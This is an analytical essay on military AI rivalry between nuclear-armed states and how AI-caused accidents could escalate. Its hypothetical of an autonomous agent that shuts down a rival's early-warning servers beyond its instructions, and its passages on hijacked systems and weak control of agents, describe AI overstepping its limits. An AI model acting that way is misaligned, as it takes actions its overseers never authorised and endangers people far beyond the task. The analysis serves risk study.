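# Military AI competition between nuclear-armed states and the problem of avoiding escalation after an accident

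## What counts as an accident between nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are investing in military AI, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Military AI ranges from software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets to autonomous weapons and programs that act on computer networks. Any of these can do harm that nobody in authority ordered. When the harm falls on another nuclear-armed state, that state's government has to decide whether to believe it was an accident, and the government whose system caused it has to decide how much to reveal in order to be believed.

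Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis. A runs an autonomous cyber defence program that detects intrusions into military networks and acts against their source without waiting for human approval. It detects an intrusion, traces it to servers in B and floods them with traffic until they stop working. Those servers carry data from B's early-warning radars, so B's command post stops receiving some of that data. Nobody in A's government knows about this yet, but B's officers can see that the disruption came from A. They also know that disabling the warning network would be a sensible way to begin a nuclear attack, and that if missiles are on their way, they have only minutes to respond.

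In September 2026, US and Chinese security experts presented a case much like this one to their governments, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A would certainly call the event an accident afterwards, but the word covers several things, some of them only partly accidental.

### Types of escalation

Escalation happens when a conflict grows past some point that at least one side considers important. SIPRI's paper follows the usual convention of classifying escalation by the escalating government's intent. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state escalates the conflict without expecting to, probably by crossing one of its rival's thresholds. It is accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions.

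The escalation in this scenario could be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate if A's leaders order the attack on the servers to blind B. It is inadvertent if they order it believing that the servers support only B's conventional air defence. That mistake is easy to make because nuclear and conventional forces share so much equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The escalation is accidental if A's leaders ordered nothing and the program attacked because of a fault.

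Unauthorised acts are a slightly odd fit for the accidental group, since a captain who fires without orders means to fire. The shot counts as accidental because his government did not choose it. The classification therefore follows the government's intention and ignores that of the person who fires, and with a machine there may be no such person.

The categories also overlap. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives the example of a third party that attacks a state's nuclear command network under a false flag. The victim mistakes the attack for the prelude to a rival's first strike and retaliates against the rival. Johnson calls this "catalytic" escalation, and it combines one actor's plan with another's error. In the scenario, if B retaliated, it would likewise be acting deliberately on a false belief. "Accidental" would then describe the event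 that started the exchange, but little of what followed.

### Why a dark screen is frightening

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as both sides can retaliate, a surprise attack gains the attacker nothing. Second-strike capability relies on the forces that are hardest to find, mainly submarines and mobile missile launchers, and on the communications that would carry the order to them.

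The American general Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that software able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and so tempt it to launch early. According to SIPRI's paper, large and varied forces will probably remain survivable in the near term, but small ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, face more danger. A government that already doubts its second strike is more likely to interpret a blank warning screen as a sign of attack.

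Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state receives warnings, makes decisions and issues orders about nuclear weapons. US doctrine, which Shanahan summarises, divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces. A's program did not touch any weapons, but it damaged B's monitoring, which is part of what B's leaders would rely on to decide whether they need to use their nuclear weapons.

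The scenario's timescale of minutes fits some victim states better than others. Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces ready to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. France has no such posture, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to fire and have longer to find out what happened. SIPRI's researchers consider that delay a safeguard against miscalculation.

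### Five ways a machine can do it

The same damage in the scenario could have several causes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times cites, names three: the system malfunctions, it exceeds its instructions, or an intruder compromises it. Two others are possible: the system works as designed in a situation its engineers did not foresee, or a human operator approves a wrong recommendation.

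A malfunction is the clearest case of an accident. Suppose a faulty update scrambles a table of addresses, and traffic meant for A's own test range goes to B's radar servers. A's government wanted to protect its networks, the engineers were making a routine update, and nobody intended to do anything to B. But somebody chose to connect a program with an unknown failure rate to outside networks, and B may well regard that choice as the real offence.

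Now suppose that the program worked as designed. A's government approved a rule under which the program disables any server that an intrusion comes from. A criminal gang happened to route its intrusion through B's warning network, which nobody in A had imagined, and the program applied the rule. Officials in A intended to hit back at intruders but did not intend to interfere with B's nuclear warning. Whether the result is accidental depends on how much they had authorised. If they knowingly approved attacks on foreign servers but never learned what these ones carried, the result is inadvertent escalation, because they intended the attack but could not see that it would cross a line.

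An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. For example, officers in state A might tell an agent to keep intruders out of the fleet's network, and it might do so by shutting down servers in state B, which its instructions did not allow. This counts as accidental escalation because the officers intended only to defend their own network, and the agent acted like a captain who fires without orders. The parallel is loose, because investigators can question a captain about his motives and his government can court-martial him in public, but they can do neither with software. A's claim that the escalation was accidental also means little unless the instructions were tight, since an order to protect the network by any means available leaves an agent almost nothing to exceed. Shanahan expects enforcing limits on an agent to be far harder than giving it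 a task.

If an outsider takes over A's program and turns it on B, the damage is intentional, but A did not intend it. This is Johnson's catalytic escalation, with A's own equipment as the false flag. Systems built on machine learning are particularly vulnerable to such tampering, according to SIPRI's paper. A did not authorise the act, but B would correctly see it as an attack and wrongly attribute it to A. A may not discover the intruder for days, so its first statement to B, that the system malfunctioned, could be honest but false.

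An operator acting on a wrong recommendation is the hardest case to call an accident, because a person gave the order. For example, software might wrongly identify servers in state B as staging an attack, and an officer in state A might approve a strike on them. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny automation bias. Stress and lack of time make it worse.

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells it in detail. An analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from the manifest of a Chinese ship in the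 Middle East. The chatbot wrongly answered that the ship carried parts for making nuclear weapons. The analyst wrote this up as a formal intelligence report, with help from AI again, and it went out across the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. The account comes from four people who spoke to CNN anonymously, and neither the Pentagon nor the command commented.

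If the troops had gone aboard, Beijing would have seen American forces carrying out an American order. Washington could not have truthfully said that nobody ordered the boarding. Its honest defence would have been that it gave the order because a chatbot got something wrong. The boarding would still have counted as accidental escalation, because it was a mistaken action, but that defence is much more awkward to give a foreign government in the middle of a war than saying nobody gave the order.

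All five cases look the same from B's command post. The radar data has stopped, and the traffic that stopped it came from A's machines, even in the hijacking. Only A has the evidence that would distinguish the cases: the faulty update, the rule, the wording of the agent's instructions, the access logs, and whatever was on the officer's screen. B could not work through that evidence in minutes even if it had it. What B sees is also equally consistent with A having acted on purpose. B cannot assume that A knows the cause, either. Shanahan points out that leaders may be unaware that AI shaped the information in front of them. If so, A's ministers could sincerely describe a machine's error as a human one, or the reverse.

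### Where nuclear-armed forces use AI now

The public record is fairly good on the United States, patchy on China and Russia, and close to empty on the other six.

Some American military uses of AI are beyond dispute. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its in-house generative AI service, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes the uses nearest to nuclear weapons in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The US agency that handles satellite imagery relies on machine learning for much of the first sorting because there are more images than people can look at. Those images are the basis for much US targeting, including nuclear targeting. Early warning of missile attack combines infrared and radar data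 with a high degree of automation, which is a more accurate term here than AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) likewise calls the present warning systems semi-automated and treats AI as a possible improvement.

The evidence on AI in combat is mostly journalism with unnamed sources. Targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to a Washington Post account cited by Air Force Times, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources for the use of Claude, a commercial language model, in the attack, though the Pentagon has not said what Claude did. An American missile also struck an Iranian school and killed more than 150 people. Critics blamed AI, but former officials and others who knew the campaign told Albergotti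 (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. Sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence. Reporters with contacts inside the responsible government had to piece this together from leaks, and a rival's intelligence service would start with less information than they had.

Informed people disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear command and control. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly, but that indirect integration through neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Participants in a February 2026 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists assumed that AI was already in components of these systems. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since machine-sorted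 imagery that ends up in a nuclear target list could be called either "indirect" integration or a "component". Shanahan also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* says an internal Pentagon memo "hinted" at the use of Anthropic's models in areas including nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, but the memo was about removing a supplier and is weak evidence of what the software was doing.

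An article from the Irregular Warfare Center cites SIPRI work of February 2026 that documents Chinese military AI for warship management, language models for evaluating threats, and autonomous craft for surveillance and strike. These are all conventional applications. On the nuclear side, the Arms Control Association reports that the Chinese government said in a white paper of 27 November 2025 that it is improving its strategic early warning and its command and control. It is a reasonable inference that these improvements involve AI. Lora Saalman of SIPRI sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

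Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once launched. A Soviet precedent is Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once switched on, would under certain conditions enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership. Perimetr was a Cold War algorithm, not AI in the present sense. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine now lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia did not answer those strikes with nuclear weapons, so damage to a warning system does not automatically lead to nuclear use, even when the state attacked knows the damage was deliberate.

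The evidence is thinnest for cyber operations, which the opening scenario depends on. Sisson and her Chinese counterpart, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, present a defensive program that reaches into a rival's network as something to prepare for. Existing promises would not cover such a program. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses that their statement did not extend to AI within the command networks. A's cyber defence could have blinded B's radars without breaking that promise, because it made no decision about nuclear weapons.

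### Three claims about competition

What happens after the screen goes dark is up to the two governments, and the worry about an AI race is that it pushes both of them the wrong way. Spelled out, the worry consists of three claims:

1. Declared ambitions change incentives. A government that has announced that it will lead the world in AI has reasons to behave differently after an accident from one that has announced nothing.
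2. De-escalation requires convincing the adversary that the event was accidental.
3. Racing makes states less willing to share the information that would convince.

If all three claims are true, A can end the crisis only by showing B its logs, rules and code, which the race gives it most reason to hide. But each claim could be false even if the others are true, and the second matters most. If B would hold back anyway, because the damage was small or because it fears nuclear war more than it resents the injury, A's secrecy matters much less.

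## What states declare about leading in AI, and what that does to their incentives

Since 2017, governments have announced that they intend to lead in AI, but they mean different things by it. American officials now say outright that they are racing for military dominance. China's leaders promise armed forces built around AI, but not that these will be the world's best. Vladimir Putin, who made the most famous declaration, has recently played it down, and Indian generals mostly talk about catching up. If declarations affect how a government behaves after an accident, they probably affect some governments much more than others.

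### What governments have announced

In a talk that opened the Russian school year on 1 September 2017, Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). In July of that year, China's State Council had published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

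In January 2025, Donald Trump made it official US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued three memoranda on AI and data on 9 January 2026, and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the main memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

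Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth does not define the word and could conceivably mean agreement among Pentagon offices, but foreign readers of a strategy about AI models will probably take it in the usual sense. He also seems to regard testing as an obstacle. He wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes test, evaluation and certification. This could mean making tests easier to carry out, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

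In its press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department promises to make the United States the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". By September 2026 Trump had summarized the policy as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as part of a wider American story about a race with China.

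In March 2026, China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan commits the country to "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In the military chapters, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the leadership promises to fast-track "unmanned, intelligent combat forces", strengthen strategic deterrence (which includes nuclear weapons) and move civilian technology into the armed forces faster. The defence magazine Janes reads the plan as prioritising "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war built around AI. The military chapters are more restrained in that they don't promise to beat anyone, but they also contain no rule for trading speed against risk.

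At a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Putin took back much of his 2017 remark that the country leading in AI would be master of the world. He recalled the remark and said the situation had changed "dramatically", according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state agency TASS, also reports him saying that having the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He still wants Russia to be at the forefront, according to a report on the same speech, Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He also complained in the speech about the rising cost of the most advanced models. If Russia cannot afford to lead, he has an obvious reason to say that leading matters less.

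The Indian Army declared 2026 its year of "Networking & Data Centricity" (The Week, *Indian Army declares 2026 the 'Year of Networking & Data Centricity'*, 2026). Its chief at the time, General Upendra Dwivedi, said in January that the army needed AI "practically everywhere", but analysts interviewed in *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) worried about the gap with the United States and China. In March, the three services reportedly agreed on an AI policy that included lethal autonomous weapons among its core capabilities (*Amid Iran war, what is Indian Armed Forces' roadmap*, an article on a popular news site). A new army doctrine in October included AI training for officers and drone skills for all 1.2 million soldiers (The Tribune, *Army officers to be trained in use of AI*, 2026). The army's deputy chief, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, came closest to claiming leadership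 when he said that India could lead the world in the responsible use of military AI (The Indian Express, *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use*, 2026).

The other declarations are more modest. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 includes a plan to link sensors and weapons in a "digital targeting web" by 2027. France set up an agency for military AI in 2024 and hopes to lead Europe in the field. Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, but the policy is mostly about skills, jobs and public services.

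### Money and machines

A state's stated goals are a poor guide to what it spends, and a worse guide to what it has deployed. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a little over one per cent of a national defence request of about $1 trillion. *Is AI taking over modern warfare?*, published by Financial Express, cites a 2022 government report that India's three services each get 100 crore rupees a year for AI, a little over $10 million. China does not publish a defence budget breakdown that shows its AI spending.

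Russia's spending plans are long-term and vague. According to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*, the Kremlin said in December 2025 that its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 would make wide use of AI, and in the next sentence listed strategic nuclear forces among the programme's top priorities. A nervous reader could easily take this as a plan to put AI into nuclear forces, though it does not amount to one. Euromaidan Press' *Russia reveals war costs hit 80% of defense budget in rare admission* (2025) reports that the war in Ukraine is absorbing 80 per cent of the defence budget.

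India has the smallest of these AI budgets and doesn't claim dominance, but it has probably already used AI in combat against another nuclear-armed state. Bhattacharjya writes that its forces are thought to have used AI to identify targets and predict Pakistani behaviour during the four-day conflict of 2025. An Indian general quoted by Financial Express said the modelling that located Pakistani guns and missile units was 94 per cent accurate. In 2025 Russia began delivering drones with some AI in them, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*. An accident between nuclear-armed states could therefore easily involve a government that never announced a race, and whatever effects such declarations have would be absent from that crisis.

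### How a declaration changes behaviour

Suppose A, whose cyber defence program blinded B's radars, had announced a year earlier that it would field military AI faster than anyone else. That announcement could affect the crisis in four ways.

One possible result is that B speeds up its own programmes. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security applies the idea to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), drawing on a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. He adds a point from Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, and may even deter it from attacking, but that the harm comes from what the rival does in response.

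With AI, the process would run roughly like this. A announces that it will automate faster. B can count A's missiles from space but cannot see its software, so it has to rely more on what A says. B's planners assume that A will do as it promised, so they bring their own timetable forward and let machines make more of the decisions. A notices and concludes that it was right to hurry. Scharre fears that both will end up with forces that act faster than their leaders can follow. Automated trading has similarly contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, where regulators introduced automatic pauses. No regulator could impose a pause on states. As Michael Horowitz has argued, a state that doubts its second-strike capability is under the most pressure to automate. In the scenario, A's program might therefore encounter a warning network that B had automated in a hurry, partly because of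 A's announcement.

There is little evidence that governments respond to a rival's words, as distinct from its weapons. According to Bhattacharjya, China had been pushing its military to adopt AI for almost a decade before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, the United States is partly responding to an ambition that China has not declared.

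The effect on officials' careers is easier to see, at least in the American case. Hegseth put a single accountable leader in charge of each of seven flagship projects, with a first demonstration due within six months and a progress report every month. Another office ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and what they add to missions. New commercial models must also reach commanders within 30 days of public release. These orders all come from the Department of War strategy, which does not include a measure that counts failures. The separate strategies for the air and space forces, released in April, take the same approach, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

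Suppose A had such a system when its program blinded B's radars. The person best placed to find the faulty update is probably the project's leader, who has a monthly report due. An honest investigation might require suspending the program everywhere, which would lower the project's ranking. This could matter even if he didn't lie, because he could wait for better data, or describe the event as a network problem, while ministers are trying to work out what to tell B.

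Russia also sets public deadlines. In June 2026 the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, said that AI-assisted decisions would reach Russian air defence by November (Teslova, 2026, *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system*). He had earlier set a deadline for completing a new drone branch, which slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to November and then into 2026. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, suspects that official statements played down the organisational problems behind the delay. The branch does exist, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects it to have around 190 battalions (*Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*). The delay shows that a minister can miss a deadline and keep his post, which is weak evidence against the idea that deadlines leave officials no choice.

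A's declaration might also make it harder for A to admit a failure. A government that has called its forces the undisputed leaders in AI would have to tell a rival, and before long its own voters and allies, that one of its programs had attacked the wrong computers. It might also fear that the admission would weaken deterrence by showing B that A's systems are unreliable. How awkward the admission is depends on what A promised. Hegseth promised speed, and wrote that in his flagship projects "failure accelerates learning and improvement". A government that has publicly said it accepts imperfect systems can admit to a malfunction without contradicting itself, and B has some reason to believe the explanation. But B can then accuse A of having taken the risk knowingly. Putin's speech in November 2026 also suggests that a leader can revise a famous boast without much trouble, though he did it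 at a conference and not in the middle of a crisis.

Finally, B may interpret the accident in light of what A announced. In Swarm Forge, one of the seven American projects, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth also wants continuous experimentation in the field. Chinese analysts who found an American program inside a warning network could easily read it as dynamic pressure, or as an experiment to see how China reacts. American analysts could likewise interpret a Chinese accident in light of the Chinese plan, which refers to taking the initiative and shaping China's posture through "targeted operations".

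This last effect can arise without bad faith on either side, as long as analysts keep records of the other's declarations. It is also probably weaker than it looks. Hegseth was writing to his own bureaucracy, which he considers too slow, and the Chinese plan is written for the officials who have to carry it out. A competent intelligence service knows that ministers exaggerate to their subordinates, and it can check their words against exercises, deployments and intercepts. The declarations matter most when B has little other evidence, as it would in the first minutes after its screens went dark.

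### Is it an arms race?

Hegseth treats "the AI arms race" as an established fact. Scharre doubted that there was one, based on a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as simultaneous and abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by the rivalry between them rather than by domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the normal growth of military spending. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

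Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met two conditions for an arms race, comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but he concluded that they were not in one because military spending on AI was too small. The best estimate he had put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He also objected to the word "arms", since AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

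Recent figures for spending growth are closer to Wallace's threshold than Scharre's were, but only for the United States. The White House requested 13 per cent more for fiscal 2026 than the year before, or around 10 per cent more after inflation, and in January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, which would be a rise of about half. China's government announced increases of about 7 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. With Chinese inflation close to zero, that is faster than normal but short of an arms race, unless spending outside the official budget is growing much faster. India's defence spending fell from 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2014–15 to 2.0 per cent in 2026–27, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. If the economy grew by about 6 per cent a year over that period, defence spending still rose by a little under 5 per cent a year, which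 Wallace would have called normal.

The requirement that rivalry in AI be the cause is harder to meet. Much of the extra American money is for ships, munitions and missile defence, and Russia's spending rose because it is fighting a war. AI's share of the American budget is still small. Scharre's older figure of $5 billion covers AI research, while the Pentagon's newer figure of $13.4 billion covers autonomous systems, many of them drones. A rough comparison of the two gives growth of about 18 per cent a year, which is well inside Wallace's range, but Wallace was measuring total military spending, and any small item can grow quickly.

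So by Wallace's definition there is still no AI arms race, although that would be less clear if Congress granted Trump's $1.5 trillion. The definition suits battleships, which a government has to pay for in full, but it may miss part of the competition in AI. An army pays only a licence fee for a commercial language model, while private investors pay for most of its development, and Hegseth wants to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending. Military capability can therefore rise quickly while military spending barely moves. Scharre's answer was that private investment is mostly not in weapons. That is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the competition is. Scharre thought it was dangerous anyway. He worried mainly that states that believe they are in a race will take shortcuts on safety, and for that reason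 he advised governments not to talk about an AI arms race.

### How racing reduces care

An accident may owe as much to what happened in the years before it as to anything done on the day. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model of how competition leads careful people to take risks. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It works like this:

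1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

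A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e is 1. μ measures how much skill matters, and when it is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose two states have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. If A lowers its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 more to A than losing, so A gains about 0.009. But the cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where A would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. A therefore benefits from the cut, and B has the same incentive. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut of this size would both be 0.005. Neither then has a reason to change its level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

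The result is a disaster half the time. Each state now expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety, even though neither is reckless or mistaken about the odds. For n teams without information and with enmity e, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1, so more rivals and more enmity both reduce care.

Information makes things worse, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

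| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which have to take risks to have any chance of winning. In this case an extra rival can reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against more teams. At lower enmity, making every team's capability public can be safer than keeping it private, as the last row of the table shows. In a later technology-race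 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, the effect of information depends more on the circumstances.

In this model, declarations can affect e, the enmity between states. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins tells his officials and rivals that coming second would be close to a disaster. Putin's new position, that the latest AI does not guarantee superiority, would lower e if anyone acted on it. In the example with two states and no information, halving e removes the risk.

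The model's exact percentages should not be read as real-world estimates. Military AI competition has no finishing line, and a state that fields a targeting system six months late has not lost permanently. In the model a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whereas the accidents discussed here hurt one state first. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows how much risk it is taking. Engineers working on a new system do not know its accident rate, and Scharre points out that institutions under pressure can convince themselves that the risk is lower than it is. Despite these differences, a state that expects to lose badly by coming second still has a reason to test less.

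### Do armed forces want unreliable weapons?

A good objection to this argument is that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to insist on reliability, whatever ministers say about speed, because soldiers can die when their weapons fail. Scharre grants this, and notes that military equipment is often tougher than the commercial equivalent, even when that makes it heavier or harder to use. The Indian Express reports Shinghal as saying that an AI system trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory could fail on a real battlefield, and that armies should test AI as rigorously as any other weapon.

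But armed forces also tolerate many accidents. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, and accidents of all kinds made up nearly a third of deaths in the forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during its development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said afterwards that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Scharre, who tells this story, does not attribute the rush to a foreign rival.

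A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

The objection is strongest when a system's failure would kill the people who run it. American submarines have an extremely low accident rate, which Scharre credits to rigorous procedures, and their crews have every reason to follow them. If A's cyber program accidentally shuts down A's own network, A's officers will notice within minutes and demand a repair, but if it shuts down servers in B, nobody in A suffers at first, and perhaps nobody in A even knows. A's desire for reliable weapons therefore protects its own forces much better than it protects B's radars, and the tests most likely to catch failures that harm B would mainly benefit B.

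## Why both sides may want to stop, and what works against it

Once A's program has blinded B's radars, both governments have a good reason to leave it there, even if they distrust each other. The reasoning goes like this:

1. B has already suffered the damage, and hitting back would not undo it.
2. Hitting back at a nuclear-armed state carries some risk of nuclear war.
3. A nuclear war would cost either state far more than B could gain by hitting back.
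4. Both governments know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

Suppose losing the radar data did B 10 units of harm, a nuclear war would do it 100,000, and a strike on A's networks has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war. The expected harm to B from the strike is then 100 units, ten times the harm that provoked it. The original 10 units should not affect B's decision, because it has suffered that harm whatever it does next. B should strike only if it expects a benefit of more than 100 units, perhaps from discouraging later attacks.

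B could accept this reasoning without believing A's explanation, since a nuclear war would be as bad after an attack as after a malfunction. The main difference is that doing nothing would be more dangerous if the attack was deliberate, and extremely dangerous if missiles were about to follow.

Governments have often held back in this way. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) notes that the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Pakistan did not retaliate when an Indian BrahMos missile came down on its territory in 2022. Lin-Greenberg also cites two attacks in 2024 that did not start a full-scale war, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group that killed three American soldiers and a large Iranian missile and drone attack on Israel. Those two are weaker evidence, because Iran has no nuclear weapons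 and the United States was at war with it two years later.

According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), advocates of the theory of the "nuclear revolution" believe that nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at all levels, including the lowest. Other scholars disagree, and there is little consensus on how nuclear crises work.

### Do accidents cause wars?

Many historians doubt that accidents start wars. Lin-Greenberg finds few conflicts that broke out without a government's authorisation. Trachtenberg, drawing on half a century of work on diplomatic history, concludes in *History Teaches* that armed conflict results from a political process with its own logic. Even for the war of 1939, he endorses the view of his teacher, Raymond Sontag, that a series of diplomatic moves produced a world war that Hitler had not set out to start. Governments chose each step and misjudged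 where the steps led, so the war was partly unintended, but no malfunction caused it. If Trachtenberg is right, the danger from the blinded radars depends mostly on how close A and B already were to fighting.

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, call the belief that accidents cause wars the "accidental war fallacy". They worry that if Taiwan and the United States believe this, they will act so tentatively that they look weak to China. They want Taiwan to arm faster, which gives them a motive to play down the danger of accidents, but they are right that fearing accidents also has drawbacks.

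Robert Jervis makes a less reassuring point, that states' security policies can produce wars they could have avoided without giving up any core value. A war can therefore be needless even if leaders authorised every step. B's retaliation would also be a decision, so a historian might later classify the resulting war as deliberate even if the two sides could have avoided it.

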